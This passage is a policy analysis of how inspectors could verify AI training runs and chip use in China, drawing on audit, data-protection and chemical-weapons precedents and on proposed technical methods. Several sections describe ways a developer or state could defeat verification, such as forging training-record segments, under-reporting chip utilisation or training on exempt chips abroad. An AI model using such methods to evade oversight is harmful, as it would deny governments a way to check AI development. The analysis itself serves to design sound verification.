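South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got more cooperation from DeepSeek. In February the company appointed a local representative, admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law and suspended new downloads of its app. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' information to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. It had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, and the app returned to Korean stores on 28 April, less than three months after the commission's first questions.

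Neither regulator reported that DeepSeek had cited China's blocking rules. The Korean questions were narrow, and the commission could check some of the answers by observing what the app sent over the internet. DeepSeek also had a clear reason to cooperate, since it wanted new Korean users. The Korean inquiry did not require it to open its servers in China. The case is a good guide for questions about how a service handles its users' data, but little help to an inspector who needs training logs.

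### How American inspectors got access to Chinese audits

American regulators spent more than a decade trying to inspect private records in China before they succeeded. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which record how they checked a company's accounts. China refused full inspections, citing sovereignty and state secrecy. In a 2013 agreement, China promised to provide documents for individual investigations, but the PCAOB found its cooperation inadequate.

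Pressure grew in April 2020, when the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, then listed in New York, revealed that it had invented several hundred million dollars of sales. In December the United States passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB declared that it lacked full access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. By August 2022 American officials had identified more than 150 companies at risk of a trading ban, and Congress was considering shortening the three-year limit to two.

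China began to make concessions in 2022. In April its securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials should lead such inspections. On 12 August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which reduced the sensitive material that future inspections might cover. Two weeks later the PCAOB signed a protocol with the Chinese securities regulator and finance ministry.

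Under the protocol, the PCAOB could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese side. Its inspectors could see complete working papers, keep the information they needed and interview the auditors. For some material, such as personal details, they could use "view-only" procedures. The Chinese securities regulator stressed that the documents would pass through Chinese authorities, which would also take part in the interviews. Each government could therefore say that the agreement fit its own principles.

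More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn inspecting KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had gained complete access for the first time. In reports published in May 2023, it identified serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits it examined and three of the four PwC audits. In these audits, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That does not mean that the accounts were false, and eight audits are too few to estimate how often the firms made such mistakes. Still, the findings suggest that the inspectors saw more than papers prepared to impress them.

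### Could AI testers get a similar agreement?

The threat of delisting had a set date and left officials little discretion, so China could calculate when its companies would lose access to American investors. The AI Act allows large fines and a ban from the market, but the Commission must choose to use these powers, and the developer can challenge its decision in court. American officials have no equivalent law for AI tests. Delisting would not threaten Z.ai or MiniMax either, because both sold their shares in Hong Kong. A ban on paid services could hurt a developer, but people would keep the weights they had already downloaded.

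The audit inspectors also wanted a narrow set of records. Working papers cover one company's accounts for a particular year, and they are far less valuable to a competitor than unreleased weights would be, because a competitor cannot use them to copy the company's product. The closest AI equivalent is the technical documentation that the AI Act already requires, perhaps with a fixed list of training records that inspectors could view but not copy. Timing would still be a problem, because an audit inspection is useful a year after the audit, while a test meant to prevent a dangerous release has to come before it.

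China's securities regulator and finance ministry supervised the auditors and could tell them to cooperate. AI has no such established channel. A foreign tester might need CAC, MOFCOM and the justice ministry all to agree. The US and China could use their dialogue on AI to appoint one Chinese agency to coordinate them, and the EU would need a similar arrangement of its own.

Hong Kong might again be a suitable place to meet, because inspectors could view records there without entering the mainland. But data and technology rules would still apply when the developer moved material out of the mainland. An unreleased checkpoint could need an export licence to go to Hong Kong, so an AI agreement would have to address export licensing as well as Article 36.

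## Inspecting a training run in China

No international agreement limits the size of training runs. Researchers have worked out how inspectors could enforce such a limit, since neither the United States nor China is likely to accept one that the other could break in secret. If the two governments agreed that developers must pass certain safety tests before using more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run, an inspector in China would need to know where the large stocks of AI chips are, how much computation each run used and on what data, and whether the declared run produced the declared model.

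*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking declared training runs from searching for undeclared ones. An inspector has to do both, because a developer could open an accurately declared run to inspection while training another model elsewhere.

### Finding the chips and adding up their work

Outsiders know who owns most frontier AI chips but not where most of them are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies, but its survey of large data centres located only 15% of the total. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the chips it could not trace to a company to China. Satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but may miss smaller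 ones. An agreement would therefore have to start with each government declaring its sites.

Inspectors can check a declared site in person, by video or by timing signals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the camera and a newer method that measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the server. An operator can delay the response to make a chip seem farther away, but can make it seem closer only if another machine can impersonate it.

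The inspector then estimates the computation C from the number of chips *n*, their top speed *r*, the share *u* of that speed they actually reach, and the running time *t*:

C = n × r × u × t.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if it ran at 40% of that speed for 60 days. This is close to the estimate for the largest Chinese training runs. The same cluster would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

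The inspector can count the chips, but the share *u* is easier to dispute. A developer could halve the apparent size of its run by reporting 20% instead of 40%. Power meters would help, because busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones, but Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best possible efficiency and power use as an unsolved research problem.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making a large training run impractical on chips that supposedly do other work. The operator would divide the chips into small groups with slow connections between them. The groups could still answer customers' questions but could not exchange updates fast enough to train one large model together.

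### Snapshots from the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using the weights in a chip's memory as evidence of what the chip has been doing. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the chip and copy the weights to the developer's storage. It would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the copy, and either store the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to or send it to a server the inspector trusts.

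The developer would keep a training record containing the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering, and read the stored snapshot hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the training record that led to that snapshot.

Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. Suppose a Chinese company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a run of roughly 10^26 FLOP. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the secret run has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past month. The chance that *s* random inspections find such a chip is

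P = 1 − (1 − 0.04 × 0.95)ˢ,

which reaches 90% with about 60 inspections a year. Shavit's own table gives the same figure for a run of this size. A run as small as GPT-3's, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would require roughly 24,000 inspections. Early snapshots would not incriminate anyone, because the developer might have stopped below the limit, so the calculation applies to runs that continue to at least twice the limit.

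This part of the method requires new firmware, and many existing chips lack the security features to support it. Shavit also found no simple way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would have to be exempt, and a developer could try to hide its training on those chips.

### What a 32-byte hash can prove

A snapshot of the 2.4 trillion parameters in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, at two bytes each, takes up 4.8 terabytes. The common hash function SHA-256 computes a 32-byte hash from that snapshot. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the parameters from the hash or to make a different file with the same hash.

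The hash alone proves nothing about training. Alibaba could fill a 4.8-terabyte file with random numbers and give the inspector a hash that looked just as genuine. It could also hash the weights of a different, permitted model.

The hash becomes useful when a person or machine that the inspector trusts opens the original file, hashes it again and compares the two results. If anyone has changed even one digit since the first hash, the results will differ. The trusted person or machine can then run the model and compare it with the training record. This examination is necessary because matching hashes show only that the file hasn't changed, not that the evidence was genuine to begin with.

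Real snapshots would be harder to handle than this example suggests. The weights alone would fill at least 60 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so each chip's hash would cover only a fragment of the model. To continue training from a checkpoint, the inspector also needs the state of the optimizer, the program that calculates how to adjust each weight. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two extra numbers per parameter. At four bytes each, they would add 19.2 terabytes and bring one checkpoint to 24 terabytes. Storing a hundred checkpoints until the inspection ended would take 2.4 petabytes.

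### Re-running part of the training

Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original. Shavit instead adapts a method called proof of learning, in which the inspector repeats only selected segments. Starting from checkpoint Wᵢ, the verification machines train on the recorded data for *k* steps and compare their result, W′ᵢ₊ₖ, with the developer's next checkpoint:

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε.

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is the largest distance the inspector will accept. The weights rarely match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

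If ε is too large, a forged segment could pass, and if it is too small, an honest developer could fail. *SciCheck* (2026) sets ε by having the verifier re-run segments of its own honest training, record the largest error and multiply it by a safety margin. Each error is divided by how far the weights moved during the segment, so that a segment in which little changed does not pass automatically. The verifier picks the segments to check at random after the developer has committed to its record, so the developer can't prepare only those segments.

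The comparison is harder when the hardware differs, for example if a Chinese developer trained on Huawei chips and the verification machines use NVIDIA's. *OVIG* (2026) addresses this by comparing gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, and allowing for the drift that different hardware produces even in an honestly reported run.

The computation needed to check a training record depends on how much of the record is false. Suppose a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is divided into 1,000 equal segments and the developer has forged 100 of them. If re-running a forged segment always exposes it, re-running 29 segments chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery. This takes 2.9% of the original computation, or about 17 days on 1,000 chips of the kind described above. If the developer has forged only ten segments, re-running 29 has about a 25% chance of finding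 at least one.

These figures also assume that the developer can't fake a segment that passes the checks, which nobody has proved. Shavit notes that researchers have found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning checks. A government-backed developer might use more computation to fake a record than it used for the real run. Inspectors can respond by keeping some of their checks secret and requiring a hash of the training data before the run begins. But hashing the data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during the run.

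### Which Chinese rules each step meets

The table follows the evidence from the data centre to the inspector's report. The draft's entries are still proposals, though interim registration already applies.

| Step | What the developer discloses | Who sees it, and where | Chinese rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Sites, owners and serial numbers | Inspectorate, perhaps abroad | CAC assessment if the list contains important data |
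| Add up the computation | Power readings and cluster logs | Inspectors on site; totals go abroad | CAC assessment for important data; the draft's cluster entry if logs reveal listed methods |
| Read the snapshots | Hashes and access to chips | Inspectors on site; hashes may go abroad | Probably none for hashes; the draft's chip-design entries if inspectors receive designs |
| Re-run segments | Checkpoints, source code and training methods | Verification machines in China | The draft's large-model entry if the material leaves or a foreign party may use it |
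| Check the data | Training data, in order | Verification machines in China | CAC assessment if important data leave; no comparable route for core data |
| Report | Pass or fail, size of error, total FLOP | Both governments | Usually none, unless the report reveals controlled material or goes to a foreign enforcement body |

The cluster entry matters because training on thousands of chips is itself a technical achievement. According to Akin, the entry covers technologies for connecting the chips, coping with failures, scheduling communication between chips and dividing work among different types of chip, in clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators that meet further thresholds. A log of hourly totals would reveal little about these technologies, but a trace of every message between chips could reveal the scheduling method, and the developer might then need a licence to send the trace abroad.

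Verification machines with only 1,000 chips would be well below that size. However, the source code from the original cluster might contain methods designed for more than 10,000 chips. The developer could rewrite the code for the smaller cluster, but the inspector would then have to check that the new version performs the same calculation.

Inspecting firmware could raise a similar problem with chip designs. Shavit recommends open-source designs for the part of the chip that protects its firmware, so that distrustful governments can look for backdoors. Publishing these designs would also help under the draft, which exempts AI technology that is already public.

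Ordinary export licensing would work badly with surprise inspections because its two stages can take nine weeks, long enough for an operator to move or alter a chip. Advance notice matters less when inspectors re-run segments of training, because the developer has already given them a hash of every checkpoint and can't replace one unnoticed. An agreement would therefore need standing permission for chip inspections, but could give officials a few days to approve work on a particular checkpoint.

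Inspectors could check the data without reading them. For example, they could send the verification machines a program that counts the documents containing working attack code, and receive only the count. Both sides would have to examine the program first, because it could be written to hide text from the data in its results. Important data could then stay in China. But if an inspection found important data, it could show MOFCOM that the developer would need a licence under the draft to export the model, which gives the developer another reason to be wary of inspections.

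### Designs that keep the material in China

The inspector does not need to receive the weights, code or data if a trustworthy system in China can examine them. Four designs are meant to make this possible. The assessments of their legal exposure are interpretations of the rules above.

| Design | Legal exposure | Technical readiness | Remaining ways to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly controlled verification cluster | Moderate, because shared control could count as foreign use of the technology | Small trials are possible, but a cluster secure against both governments has yet to be built | False records that pass the spot checks; altered hardware |
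| Secure hardware in the training chips | Low for hashes and signed logs, higher if inspectors study chip designs | Some features are common, but not in a form that would stop a determined state | Physical tampering, backdoors, older chips |
| Cryptographic proofs | Lowest, since only a proof leaves | Works for limited claims about small models | Proving a claim about one model while using another |
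| Re-running on the developer's machines | Moderate to high, because visitors may see code and logs | Possible now | Rigged machines or a selective record |

Shavit proposed a jointly controlled cluster. Both sides would have to trust its chips, and it would have no outside connection through which the developer's secrets could leak. The developer would load the files, the cluster would check them against the earlier hashes and rerun the chosen segments, and the inspector would learn only the result. In China, the inspector would worry mainly that the host government could alter the machines between visits. The developer would worry that the foreign side had hidden a way to copy its weights.

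*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The design is meant to reduce the amount of equipment that both sides must trust. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without processing data, would let the developer check that only hashes go to the inspector. The inspector could later demand the original data behind any hash to examine in a separate facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

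That device is still a design. It would mainly stop a developer from sending the results of secret work out of the data centre over the network, and it would rely on physical monitoring to catch someone carrying them out on a disk. It would also require the developer to store large amounts of customer traffic, including personal information that the foreign inspector could not freely take out of China.

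Security features in chips would produce evidence during training. Baker and colleagues think these features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they warn of untrusted suppliers. Beijing has been suspicious of such features in American chips. In July 2025 CAC summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. An American inspector would have similar doubts about a Chinese chip that certified its own logs.

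Software can also keep a signed record of training. The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) fingerprints the model at every update and replays a random selection of updates. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, this lengthened training by at most 19%. That would add up to about 11 days to a 60-day run, a delay that a company racing its competitors would notice. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't forge or extract the code of an obfuscated program on its own computers. That assumption may be good enough for a research leaderboard, the use that Liu and Sharma describe, but a government would have far greater resources to break the program.

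Cryptographic proofs fit Chinese law best. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer proves that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. Proving a whole training run this way is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

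Liang and colleagues, some of whom work at Peking University, offer a narrower proof, which covers only a finished model's test score. The developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves what score the committed weights achieve. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The auditor learns nothing about the training data or the amount of computation used in training. The method could therefore support a rule that certain models must pass a safety test, but not a limit on training runs.

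On-site re-running needs the least new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as currently deployable, although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits whose highest level, meant to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. Inspectors could therefore catch careless cheating long before they could rule out well-planned deception.

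Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the quickest measures to introduce because they need no complex equipment. In China they may be among the hardest to introduce, since secrecy and espionage laws could put employees who talk to a foreign inspector at risk. An agreement would have to specify which questions staff may answer and protect those who answer them.

The most practical combination for a first agreement would be random visits to declared data centres and a small verification cluster on the mainland. The visits would show whether the chips are where the developer says they are, and the cluster would test some of the training record without sending it abroad. This would not give either government certainty, but it would make cheating harder and give engineers experience with equipment that is still mostly at the design stage.

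### Chemical-weapons inspections in China

China already lets international inspectors into sensitive private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The State Council issued regulations on the relevant chemicals in December 1995, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the treaty a year later. The treaty took effect in April 1997. The regulations let the state license producers and collect the reports it needs for its declarations. A national office, now in the industry ministry, deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has carried out hundreds of inspections in China.

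The treaty already settles many questions that an AI inspector would have to negotiate. Each country can reject named inspectors before they are assigned to visits. The inspectors bring approved equipment, which the host can examine on arrival, and they analyse samples on site where possible. They give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting plants that make certain toxic chemicals and 120 hours before visiting many ordinary chemical plants. A government can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host may then cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns by other means.

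An AI agreement could use the same division of work. The Chinese government would declare data centres and order their operators to cooperate, a national office would accompany the inspectors, and the verification cluster would serve as the on-site laboratory. Article 36 of the Data Security Law already refers to treaties. The State Council could write an exemption into its technology-export regulations, but it can't override a statute by regulation. An agreement that allowed important data to leave China without the usual assessment would probably differ from existing statutes, so the Standing Committee would have to approve it under China's law on treaties.

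Chemical plants are easier to inspect than training runs for two reasons. A sample can reveal a banned substance without revealing how to run the factory, whereas a model checkpoint contains the product itself. Chemistry also changes slowly, while an agreement on training runs might have to revise its limit every year or two as developers learn to do more with less computation.

Governments have also gone to great lengths to protect their secrets under the convention. No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. When the United States joined, the Senate insisted that chemical samples collected on US territory not be sent to foreign laboratories, and Congress let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. China would probably ask for the same rights over checkpoints.

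### The American restrictions

Chinese inspectors would meet similar barriers in the United States. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited transactions that give China, or people and companies linked to it, access to large sets of sensitive data about Americans. For health data, the rule applies to sets covering more than 10,000 people, which is close to China's own limit for sensitive personal information. The American rule is stricter in that it also covers anonymized or encrypted data. It exempts transfers that federal law or an international agreement authorizes, so a treaty could remove this barrier on the American side.

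Access to models could be harder to guarantee. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under immediate export control. The order covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, according to a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's Commerce Development Promotion Center (2026). Anthropic would have needed a licence for each transaction. It could not distinguish foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it cut off all users within hours.

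The department relaxed the order for trusted American organisations, then withdrew it on 30 June. The Shenzhen centre reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future model releases, and report malicious activity. The centre suggested in its June bulletin that the order relied on an existing control category for AI model weights. That is doubtful because, according to ChinaTalk, Washington had rescinded the rule containing that category in May 2025.

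The order went further than China's October draft, which does not control the use of a model through an API. A Chinese inspector in California would have needed an American licence even to send a prompt to Mythos 5, as would a British tester from AISI. The order lasted less than three weeks and covered two models, so it is weak evidence of normal American policy. But it gives Beijing a reason to doubt that one official's promise of access would hold if another issued a sudden order. An inspection agreement would need to bind both countries' export-control authorities and limit their power to suspend visits.

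### Chinese training runs hosted abroad

Some Chinese companies train models outside China, partly because American export controls make the best chips hard to get at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and used the data to train a model on rented servers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres.

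If the training run takes place abroad, the legal questions arise earlier. The data-export rules apply when the training data leave China, whether over a network or on a physical drive, and the technology rules apply when listed source code leaves. But the new weights are created in Malaysia, and the test in MOFCOM's explanation of the draft is whether technology moves from inside China to abroad. On that reading, a Malaysian inspector could examine the new checkpoints without a Chinese export licence, and Article 36 would not apply to logs that had never been stored in China.

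This reading has limits. If the company copied the weights back to Beijing and sent them out again, it would be exporting them from China. A licence for the original code could also bar the company from showing it to anyone else. And after the Manus case, a developer can't assume that a foreign address puts its technology beyond the reach of Chinese officials.

The October draft would make some of these projects easier. According to Akin, Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres overseas could get automatic licences. The wording does not obviously cover rented servers like those in Malaysia. A company with its own centre might therefore send its code abroad more easily, and the host country's inspectors could then visit a large training run.

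Host governments could make inspection a condition of using local data centres. They would have to apply it to every foreign developer, or Chinese companies would object to being singled out. Even then, developers could move to a country with fewer demands. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have to count the chips that each country's companies use anywhere in the world. If it covered only chips on each country's territory, a Chinese developer could avoid the limit by training in Malaysia, and an American one by training in the Gulf.
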